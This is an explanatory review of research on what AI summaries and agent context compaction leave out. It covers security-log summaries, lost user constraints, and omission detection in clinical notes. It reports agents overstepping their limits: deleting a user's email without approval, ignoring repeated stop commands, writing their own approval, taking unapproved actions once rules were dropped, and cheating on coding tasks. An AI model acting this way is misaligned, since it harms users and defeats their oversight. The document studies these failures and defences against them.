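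Analysts also miss details. One analyst read several articles about a network of hijacked MikroTik routers without noticing that many of the devices came with a blank administrator password. The team's AI research system included that fact in its draft.

### Summarising logs one segment at a time

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built an agent that investigates security incidents by running tools and reading their output. When the output is too long, the software splits it into segments. A model summarises the first segment, then updates the summary after reading each later one. The agent receives only the final summary.

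The researchers ran the agent with and without this summariser on 25 incidents with 229 questions. The table shows GPT-5's average percentage of correct answers.

| Type of evidence | With summariser | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | 76.3 | 64.9 |
| Network traffic | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Malware | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Emails and other files | 80.5 | 81.0 |

Summaries helped with memory and network data, which produce long logs, and made little difference elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more, between 12.5 and 31.9 points, but part of that gain came from being able to finish. Without summaries, it ran out of context in seven incidents, whereas GPT-5 never ran out.

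Jajodia and colleagues conclude that the summariser keeps the important details. Their test can't establish that, because it counted correct answers, not the facts kept in the summaries. The summariser also knew the question, so it could drop ten facts, keep the one needed for the answer and still get full marks.

The method is especially weak on facts whose importance becomes clear only later. Suppose the opening segment records a single login from an unfamiliar address, and the fourth shows that the attacker used that address. If the early summary left out the login, the model can't restore it without running the tool again. Repeated rewriting adds to the risk. If each of five passes has a 95% chance of keeping a fact from the opening segment, the chance that it survives all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

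A summary can also preserve the wrong evidence. When asked which address had scanned a network for openings, weaker models chose the one that had sent the most packets, while stronger models looked for the pattern of a scan. A busy backup server could easily send the most packets without scanning anything. Jajodia and colleagues list such shallow investigation among the three main causes of failure for six older models, but not for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

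Nguyen and colleagues also measured summaries by their effect on a later task. A small classifier was slightly better at identifying the techniques in threat reports when it read GPT-3.5's summaries instead of the full text. The summaries may have removed some of the techniques along with distracting text.

### Using rules to find what a model left out

Rules can list everything with a recognisable format, and models are better at judging which items matter. A check for missing indicators could combine them:

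1. A program lists every address, domain, hash and path in the source. For a malware log, it lists only those that the malware created or modified.
2. It converts the items to a standard form and groups near-identical ones. (Reports often write login-update[.]example so that nobody clicks on it by accident, and a plain text search would miss the match.)
3. It removes every item that the model's list or summary already contains.
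4. A person or a model looks at each remaining group, together with the events that produced it, and decides whether the reader needs it.

In the malware test, the created-or-modified rule listed about 80 items per log. Removing Claude's answers would leave about 70 to check, including the 25 real indicators that Claude missed, so more than a third would be real omissions even before any grouping. The rule that lists everything would leave over 350 items to check, and only 7% would be real omissions.

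None of these studies tested the whole procedure, although *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also combines pattern matching with a model to extract addresses and hashes. The final step is the least certain, since a model that ignored a file because it looked ordinary may dismiss it again, so the reviewer needs to see the event behind it.

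A check for missing content has to start from the source. Chen and colleagues built a research system that instead verifies a model's claims against outside databases. It raised the precision of technique identification for all four models, but recall fell slightly for each.

### What an inventory cannot find

This check would find nothing wrong with the manager's summary of the invented break-in, because the only item with a recognisable format is the attacker's domain, which the summary includes. The missing logs and the unpatched server are described in ordinary prose, so detecting their omission requires the more general detectors.

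A summary can also keep every item but lose the context. It may list the right hashes but attach them to the wrong programs, or put the events in the wrong order. It may name a suspected group without saying that analysts had only medium confidence in the link. Techniques often have no fixed wording or format to search for, as Sigma's low recall suggests. The inventory doesn't test reasoning either, so a report can contain every indicator and still draw the wrong conclusion, much as a vulnerability report can give the right verdict for the wrong reason.

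The inventory is also only as complete as its source, so it can't reveal evidence that an agent never collected.

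## What is lost when a model summarises its own working history?

A reader who doubts a summary of a threat report can check the report itself, but an agent that runs short of space summarises its own history and then works from the summary alone. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, blamed such a summary after an agent mass-deleted her email. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and had told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting messages anyway.

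In posts that Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog, Yue wrote that the same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier history with a shorter version, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

This is Yue's own explanation, and she did not think it was complete. In a later post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. Her screenshot shows the agent carrying on after she had told it three times in three minutes to stop. A lost instruction could explain why the agent began deleting emails, but not why it continued after she had just told it to stop.

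### How compaction works

A model keeps no memory of its own between calls. Each time the agent's software calls the model, it sends the history again, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of every tool. The history grows until it nears the limit of the context window, and compaction then takes place in four steps:

1. The software compares the length of the history with a threshold. Compaction starts when ℓ(H) ≥ α × L, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the context window and α is a chosen fraction. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, it starts at 102,400. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, give 90% to 95% as the usual range for α.
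2. The software sends the model the whole history with a request to summarise it. Anthropic's standard prompt asks for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and the next steps. The prompt that OpenClaw uses has seven fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.
3. The summary replaces the history. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, normally stays in place.
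4. The agent continues, and its history grows again from the summary. The next compaction therefore summarises the previous summary along with the newer work.

The full transcript often remains on disk, but the model receives only what the software sends. The software could write a new summary from the full transcript for every message, but Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 this way with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Agents therefore keep using the earlier summary, and lose anything it leaves out unless that information is also somewhere they will look, such as a file they are working on.

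Summaries also grow far more slowly than the history they cover. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four older open models summarise histories ranging from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. Over that 48-fold increase, the average summary only tripled, from 981 to 3,015 tokens. The researchers report that asking for a very detailed summary made little difference, but this doesn't match their own figures for gpt-oss-120b. Its detailed summaries of long histories were four to five times as long as its concise ones, though still only about 4% of the length of the history. Ten summaries of the same long history differed considerably in content, so whether any one fact survives is partly chance.

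### The inbox experiment

Yue's instruction is a side constraint, a user's standing instruction on how a task may be done. The task is the same without it, so an agent can lose the instruction and still seem to be making good progress.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b and a simulated inbox of 460 emails. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Compaction happened once, at 100,000 tokens, with OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

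In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted email without approval in 30 of them. When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the number fell to 13.

The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions, even though the prompt had a heading for constraints. The agent deleted email in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 where the summary included the instruction (8%). These figures are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions continue from only 20 compaction points, each with five wordings of the next message.

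Repeating the rule did not make the agent reliable. In one session it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many side constraints survive

Wang and colleagues then wrote 15 constraints of five kinds, three of each:

| Kind | What it governs | Example |
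|---|---|---|
| Action | What the system may do | Draft emails, but let the user send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Never include the user's name |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

The researchers inserted each constraint into 50 long histories from each of three datasets, covering ordinary chat, tool use, and long research tasks. A fourth dataset had 126 constraints that people wrote in real requests for software changes. GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was still in the summary, and agreed with a human on all 50 cases they both checked.

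On average, 17% of the inserted constraints survived. The table shows the percentage retained with two of the models.

| Model and summary prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat | Real software requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 21.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 | not given |
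| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 | not given |

The 17% is an average of very different results from eight methods. Two of them kept almost nothing because they only cut text and do not write a summary. The four methods that used open models averaged 9%, and the two that used GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, although GPT-5.4-mini had longer histories and fewer trials. A figure for "compaction" in general is therefore a poor guide to any particular product.

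The chat results may also be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues made each long chat by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session".

Several other things affected survival:

- Shorter histories helped. With 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000, the best retention on the tool-use data was about 90%. Compacting earlier would exploit this, but it would also mean compacting more often.
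- Later constraints did better. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% survived from the first message of a tool-use history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. The researchers think this is because later messages are closer to the request for a summary. Users often state their rules at the start, which is the worst position.
- Repeating a constraint helped, but most of the gain came within ten repetitions, and there was little more after thirty.
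- Calling a constraint important raised its survival in the same tool-use test from 24% to 38%. Adding that it applied to the whole session brought no further gain.
- Process constraints survived least often. Preferences tended to do best, but even they never averaged more than 36% with the open models.

### Effective retention

A model can ignore a rule that is in its summary, or comply by luck with a rule that is missing. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour, with questions that had one compliant and one non-compliant answer. They call the result effective retention:

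ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is the share of compliant answers after compaction, and c_full is the share when the model has the full history but never received the constraint. The upper bound, c_ub, is the share when the constraint comes right after the summary.

Suppose compliance is 0.60 after compaction, 0.50 without the constraint and 0.95 at the upper bound. Effective retention is then (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.45, or about 0.22. The model would have complied half the time without the constraint, so 60% compliance means that only about 22% of the constraint's possible effect is left.

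A low score isn't always due to compaction. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt had an effective retention of 0.28. When the model had the full history, including the constraint, it complied 65.1% of the time, which would score only 0.36 on the same scale. Most of the shortfall in that test therefore came from the model failing to follow a rule it had read 100,000 tokens earlier.

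Compaction reduced compliance much more when the model could write freely and call tools instead of choosing between two answers. On six of the constraints, compliance fell from 73.4% with the full history to 31.8% after compaction. Compliance was 27.8% without the constraint, so the constraint had almost no effect after compaction.

### When the rule is missing

The inbox experiment compares the same agent before and after compaction, but after compaction the agent was also further into the job. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, avoided this problem by making the same request with and without compaction. In one test, the agent had a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of routine work, the user asked it to email an external lawyer.

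Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The summaries were deliberately short, which raised the rate. In a separate test, raising the summary's word limit from 15 to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

The model that wrote the summary affected violations more than the model that acted on it. On five company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 committed violations in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models often follow the general rules without being told. Compaction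 did not affect rules in the system prompt, because it left that prompt unchanged.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested whether shortening the history does harm even if the shortened version keeps the rules. They ran five models on simulated workplace tasks, such as restoring a faulty production system, where the agent could prepare a change but needed approval to carry it out. No agent exceeded its authority in 100 runs with the full history, or in 100 runs with a summary that kept the limits. When the summary omitted the limits, agents exceeded their authority in 87% of runs.

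The 87% comes from four tasks where violations were especially common, and the rate across all ten tasks in the wider test was 62%. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so their results show how much harm a missing rule can do, but not how often rules go missing. Agents without the rules did no harm when no forbidden action was available.

### Why task scores hide the loss

An agent can lose its rules and still do well on a benchmark. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues tested compaction on three sets of long tasks, which required agents to reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs or train small language models. They varied the point at which compaction started, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest.

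Earlier compaction made no measurable difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000 tokens, and its score for reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 with late compaction to 0.38 with the earliest. The study used few tasks and ran each only twice per setting, so it could have missed small effects on the other two models.

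The summaries preserved the rules much less well. The program-building tasks had rules against copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work that was not original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth left out about two, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Across all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some of the increase over time may come from the mix of models, because GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and lost the most rules.

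Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. The users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction, and 81% of them survived the next summary. The losses depended on what the constraint was about:

| Type of constraint | Lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Users' instructions on how to work thus disappeared about six times as often as their instructions on what to build.

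The 81% and the other study's 17% measure different things. Many of the constraints in the real sessions described the product, and a summary of unfinished work is likely to mention those. Wang and colleagues tested only rules about behaviour, inserted them into unrelated histories, and mostly used weaker models. Even among the instructions on how to work, nearly two thirds survived in the real sessions, so 17% is probably too low for a leading coding agent after one compaction. But a long session can have many compactions, and a rule that one summary leaves out will not return unless the user repeats it.

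Task scores hide these losses for two reasons. First, the agent can recover most of what it needs for the task. The goal doesn't change, and the agent can reread its code and notes on disk, but the rules exist only in the conversation. Second, the score usually measures the product, so an agent can break a rule and still get full marks.

Suppose the manager in the invented break-in tells the agent to find out how far the attacker got, but not to restart any server without approval, because a restart would erase evidence in memory. After compaction, the agent still has the log files and its notes, but not the instruction about restarts. It restarts a server to install the missing update, then correctly reports that the attacker reached two servers. A test that checks only this answer would give the agent full marks, and the agent may be right when it says it has finished answering the question,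 even though it restarted a server without approval.

Losing a rule doesn't always lead an agent to break it. The agents that cheated in the program-building runs started before the first compaction, so a rule lost in compaction can't have been the original cause.

### What a summary can preserve

Some loss is unavoidable. Tirmazi and colleagues compare compaction to a problem with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice reads the whole history and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob must then use only that message to answer a question Alice did not know in advance. They prove that the shortest summary from which a model can answer a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest message that would work for Bob. Mathematicians already know minimum message lengths for many versions of the Alice and Bob problem, and these minimums also apply to every summariser,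 however capable.

For example, suppose an agent lists the N software packages that a company uses, out of U possible packages, and must later say whether any given package is on the list. To answer without error, its summary needs at least

log₂ C(U, N) ≥ N × log₂(U / N) bits

where C(U, N) is the number of different lists of N packages. With 1,000 packages out of about a million, that is roughly 10,000 bits, or half the length of a plain list that uses 20 bits per package. No choice of wording can reduce it to a sentence.

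The researchers also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses and told it that the summary would only have to show whether a given address was on the list. The model wrote summaries of about 14,000 bits, or 1,800 characters, that described the general kinds of address. Using these summaries, it got 50% to 56% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, which is no better than guessing. It got 2% wrong with the full list still in view. In theory, even the best possible summary of that length would get about 26% wrong.

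The proof covers a single compaction. Later compactions work from the summary, so they can only lose more information. The proof also doesn't show how easily a real model could produce the best possible summary.

These limits matter for long lists of arbitrary details, such as the indicators in a malware log, but they can't explain why agents lose their rules. Yue's instruction was seven words, and the rules in Chen's tests took up about 47 tokens. A summary of several hundred tokens has room for them, so the loss comes from how the summariser selects content.

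### Storing rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every constraint that should govern future replies. On the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

Taking the decision away from the summariser worked much better. The researchers built an extractor around Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to check each user message as it arrives for instructions that would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later. The extractor adds each such instruction to a separate list, in one sentence, with the words that support it. The software appends this list to the summary at each compaction.

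The list contained 90.3% of the constraints from the chat histories, 93.7% from the tool-use histories and 95.1% from the research histories. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra work took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

The researchers wrote these constraints themselves and worded them clearly, so the extractor may miss more of the vague or indirect rules that real users give. Retention measures only recall, so a list that copied every user message would score 100%, even though it would burden the agent with instructions that no longer apply. The software also needs a way to remove rules. For example, "don't act until I tell you to" should come off the list once the user has approved the deletions.

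Other researchers have built similar systems. Chen's software copies the rules back into the history after every compaction, which reduced violations to zero in the main test. The system in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) stores safety constraints separately and, when a task resumes, restores those that apply. With a separate list of rules, software can also check that each one appears in the new summary.

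But an agent can still break a rule that is in its context, as it did in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions with a reminder. The delete tool in that experiment ran as soon as the agent called it. For actions that are hard to undo, software that refuses the command until the user approves it would be safer, whatever the summary contains.

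## Why do models fail to notice what is missing?

When a user's rules are on a separate list, software can check a summary for each one by name. Without a list, an alternative is to give a model the source and the summary and ask whether anything is missing. Models have often done this badly, even on tests that a simple program could pass perfectly.

### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 texts were poems, number sequences, and proposed software changes on GitHub. The original and the copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The researchers scored the lists by F1, so a model could not do well by copying out the whole original.

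Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%, both with extended thinking. Both scored over 95% on number sequences, but no model scored above 40% on code. Thinking added only about 5 points on average for these two models.

The researchers also ran two easier versions of the test on three models. In one, they put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. In the other, they inserted extra lines and asked the model to find them. The table shows F1 in percent.

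| Model and text | Deleted lines | Deleted lines, gaps marked | Inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, poems | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, code | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, poems | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, poems | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, code | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

(GPT-4.1 mini and Llama have identical scores on code with marked gaps, and again with a different marker, which looks like a copying error.)

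On average, the models scored 57 points higher on inserted lines than on deleted ones. That gap probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to detect, because the inserted lines were about Harry Potter characters and the prompt said so. A model could pick them out of a poem without comparing the two texts.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and the same ones were still at the top of the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* in June 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. An agent could also avoid the problem by writing a short program to compare the texts.

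### Does attention explain it?

Language models of this kind use a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network compares a query with the key of every earlier token and takes more information from the tokens whose keys match. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because a deleted line has no key in the copy for a query to match. Marking the gaps supplies a key, and doing so raised the three models' average scores by about 18 points.

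That result fits the explanation but is a weak test of it, because a marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help any reader, including a human. The researchers also did not measure attention inside the models.

The deleted line is still in the original, where the model can attend to it, so a model could check the copy for each line of the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4% on number sequences even without extended thinking, which shows that models can sometimes notice what is missing. The attention explanation may explain why a model misses a gap in a quick reading, but it doesn't show that a model must miss the gap if it checks line by line.

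Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing, partly because the same number of wrong answers lowers F1 more when there are fewer deletions to find. For example, a model that finds 80% of the deleted lines and wrongly lists five others has an F1 of 0.84 with 50 deletions, but 0.70 with ten.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that doesn't depend on attention. To notice a missing item, a reviewer first has to think of it, which is the same work as writing the list. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, models caught extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. They used mostly open models, so the ratio may be smaller for leading models.

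A related test gave models a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". They did much better at judging one word at a time (F1 of 0.60 to 0.77, depending on the model's size) than at listing all the words that fitted the rule (0.26 to 0.48). Letting GPT-5.1 reason first almost closed its gap between the two tasks. Reasoning was less reliable when the task had no simple rule.

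### Building notes with one missing fact

A summary rewords its source, so nobody can find its omissions by matching lines. Fox and colleagues studied this harder case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes and the transcripts of the consultations they describe. They needed notes that certainly lacked one particular fact. Clinicians' own notes could not serve as the answer key because of their many discrepancies with the transcripts, described earlier. The researchers built their own key in four steps:

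1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and gave a quotation to support each one. Other model calls then looked for unsupported facts, trivial facts, important gaps and anything that could not have come from the transcript.
2. A model used the transcript and the list to correct the clinician's note. This became the sound version.
3. A model found every place where the note stated a chosen fact. The researchers then removed the fact from all of those places, or only from the main one.
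4. Models from different companies checked that the removal had worked and that the note still read naturally.

The researchers tested the first step on 27 consultations for which people had already written fact lists. The model found 646 of the 650 listed facts. The corrected notes were less reliable, and 17 of 98 still failed the strictest check.

Removing a fact completely was surprisingly hard. About a third of the facts in the notes appeared more than once, and only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed the final check.

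The main test paired sound notes with flawed ones. The flawed note lacked a fact in 293 pairs and had an added or altered statement in 202. All the consultations were simulated or used actors as patients.

### Eight ways to ask a judge

The researchers then built eight LLM judges by combining three two-way choices. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

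They scored each judge on how well it distinguished the two notes in a pair:

score = share of pairs in which the flawed note rates lower + ½ × share of ties

For example, one judge rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same rating in 63%. Counting each tie as half, its score was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In practice a judge sees only one note, so the last two columns show how often each design flagged a note with an omission and how often it flagged a sound one.

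| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Score: additions and alterations | Score: omissions | Omissions flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
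| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges preferred the sound note in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, counting ties as half, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions. Nobody had asked the judges in the first four rows about omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. The judges in the last four rows were asked, but they still either flagged about a third of the sound notes or missed over 90% of the omissions.

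All eight designs used the same OpenAI GPT model with its reasoning switched off, because the researchers wanted to reflect the time and money that companies usually spend on such checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they tested with two of the prompts, also did far better on additions and alterations than on omissions. But its completeness judge, when asked once for a score, flagged 19.9% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

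When the researchers counted any score below 10 as a flag, the same Gemini judge caught 44.9% of omissions with a 9.6% false alarm rate. This is within the 10% limit they set for a usable detector, and it catches more omissions than either method they recommend. They found this threshold by trying several on the test data, so it may not work on other data. Still, their finding that ordinary judges can't usefully detect omissions in single notes applies only to the GPT model at those settings.

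### Why rewording, voting and optimisation did little

Most changes to the prompt made the judge more or less likely to flag notes in general, without helping it tell flawed notes from sound ones. The researchers saw the same effect on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled wrong statements. Although MEDEC has no omissions, asking the judge to check for completeness as well raised the share of flawed texts it flagged from 88% to 97%, and the share of sound texts from 53% to 73%.

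Asking the judge eight times reduces random variation in its answers, but it can't help much if the judge overlooks the same fact every time. For the completeness judge with a 0–10 scale, asking eight times raised the score on omissions from 0.585 to 0.634.

The instructions for the researchers' own commercial judge included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line didn't improve detection, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6%. The false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, which was still too high by their standard.

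GEPA is a program in which a model studies a prompt's mistakes, rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In the main experiment, GEPA's best prompts made almost no difference on new notes. One lowered the score on omissions by 2.3 points out of 100 and another raised it by 0.4.

However, an earlier GEPA run had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one. The prompt performed poorly at first because the model had reasoning turned off and little room to carry out the instructions. With reasoning on, the same prompt's score on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669.

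### Turning absence into presence checks

A presence check is a yes-or-no question about whether a text contains one specific fact. "Does this note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives a model something specific to look for, while "Is anything missing from this note?" does not. For the manager's incident summary, a presence check might be "Does this summary mention the 36 hours of missing logs?"

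Fox and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from having a list of facts and how much from answering a separate question about each one. They used 131 pairs with omissions, all held out from the prompt searches.

| Method | Score on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.570 |
| One overall rating, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One overall rating, with reasoning | 0.670 |
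| One overall rating, with the list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| A "present" or "absent" answer for every fact | 0.786 |

They attribute about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786 to the list, and the rest to the separate answers. This split is rough because they ran the judge with the list only once, and its score was within the range of their best ordinary judge. Even with the list, the judge used only four different ratings for all 198 notes, so one missing fact often left the rating unchanged. Having a judge rate several general qualities separately didn't help either, and it scored 0.568 on the full set of omissions.

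The test may favour this method, because the researchers also built their answer key by listing facts from transcripts. A simpler program with different prompts scored 0.801 on the same pairs, so the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts. But that program also lists facts from the transcript. The test defines an omission as a transcript fact missing from the note, and clinicians might define it differently.

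### Two working methods

The researchers built two detectors from presence checks. In one, a model lists the facts in the transcript, a second step removes weak facts and grades the rest by importance, and a third step checks whether the note contains each fact.

The pipeline then flags a note if any fact graded critical is absent. Averaging the answers works badly because one missing fact out of about 38 lowers coverage by only 2.6 points. Sound notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with omissions averaged 92.9%. In the held-out pairs, the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% of omissions, compared with 7.6% for averaging at the same false alarm rate.

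The other detector is GEPA's prompt with reasoning switched on. It lists and checks the facts in one call, and flags any note it rates below 10. The table compares the two detectors on the full test.

| | Pipeline | GEPA's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Score on additions and alterations | 0.661 | 0.978 |
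| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its importance | A rating below 10 |

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes and 150 have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would correctly flag 37 notes and wrongly flag 23. GEPA's prompt would correctly flag 55 and wrongly flag 53. The hospital would find more omissions with the prompt, but someone would have to reread each flagged note against its transcript to find what was missing.

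The prompt's cost advantage may be smaller than it looks, because its 36.9% result comes from a majority vote over three runs, while the price appears to cover only one. The pipeline would also need a separate judge to catch false statements, because an invented fact doesn't reduce coverage of the real ones.

### Facts that appear twice

Both methods fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. Suppose a doctor finds a positive Murphy's sign, a pain response that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The note's examination section omits the finding, but the assessment mentions it as a reason for the diagnosis. A model asked whether the note contains the finding can correctly answer yes.

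The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. GEPA's prompt caught four, or 7.0%, which is about the same as its false alarm rate. The researchers built 61 such pairs, and in 55 of them the remaining mention was under a different heading.

Whether these cases are omissions depends on how people use the note. Someone who reads only the examination section will miss the fact, though they would probably learn it from the full note. Checking each section separately might catch such cases, but the researchers haven't tested this.

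### Results on real products' notes

The researchers also tried both methods and their best ordinary judge on 261 notes from *One note in three*, their audit of AI scribes. The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

| Method | Omissions caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
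| GEPA's prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The false alarm rates are upper limits, since some of the 174 notes probably had omissions that the audit missed. Still, neither method's threshold carried over from the artificial notes. With a stricter threshold, GEPA's prompt caught 32.2% with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. It caught only two more notes than the ordinary judge, but with roughly half the false alarms. The researchers chose the new threshold on the same notes, which may make the result look better than it is.

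The pipeline's flags were at least informative. It flagged 45 notes with confirmed omissions, and in 34 of them it named a fact that an automatic comparison of the wording matched to the omission.

Fox and colleagues, who did this work at Composo, build evaluation tools commercially and could benefit from evidence that ordinary judges are inadequate. Fox, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had produced each verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But Fox had designed the study, and no outside clinician has checked the judges' outputs. In their favour, the researchers released their prompts and test notes and reported that their own commercial judge did little better than chance on omissions.

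### Do people have the same weakness?

The researchers didn't test people, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This suggests that the difference between omissions and other errors may be particular to models. But the physicians had a different task and missed most errors of both kinds, so the comparison is weak evidence that people are better than models at noticing omissions.

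### When there is no source to check against

Fox and colleagues also cite a study that seems to contradict theirs. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested LLM judges on chatbot replies about mental health. A typical omission was a reply to someone thinking of self-harm that didn't mention a crisis line. The judges found a much larger share of the omissions than of the hallucinations:

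| Judge | Hallucinations found | Omissions found | Sound replies wrongly flagged for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 15% | 72% | 51% |
| o3 | 8% | 86% | 76% |

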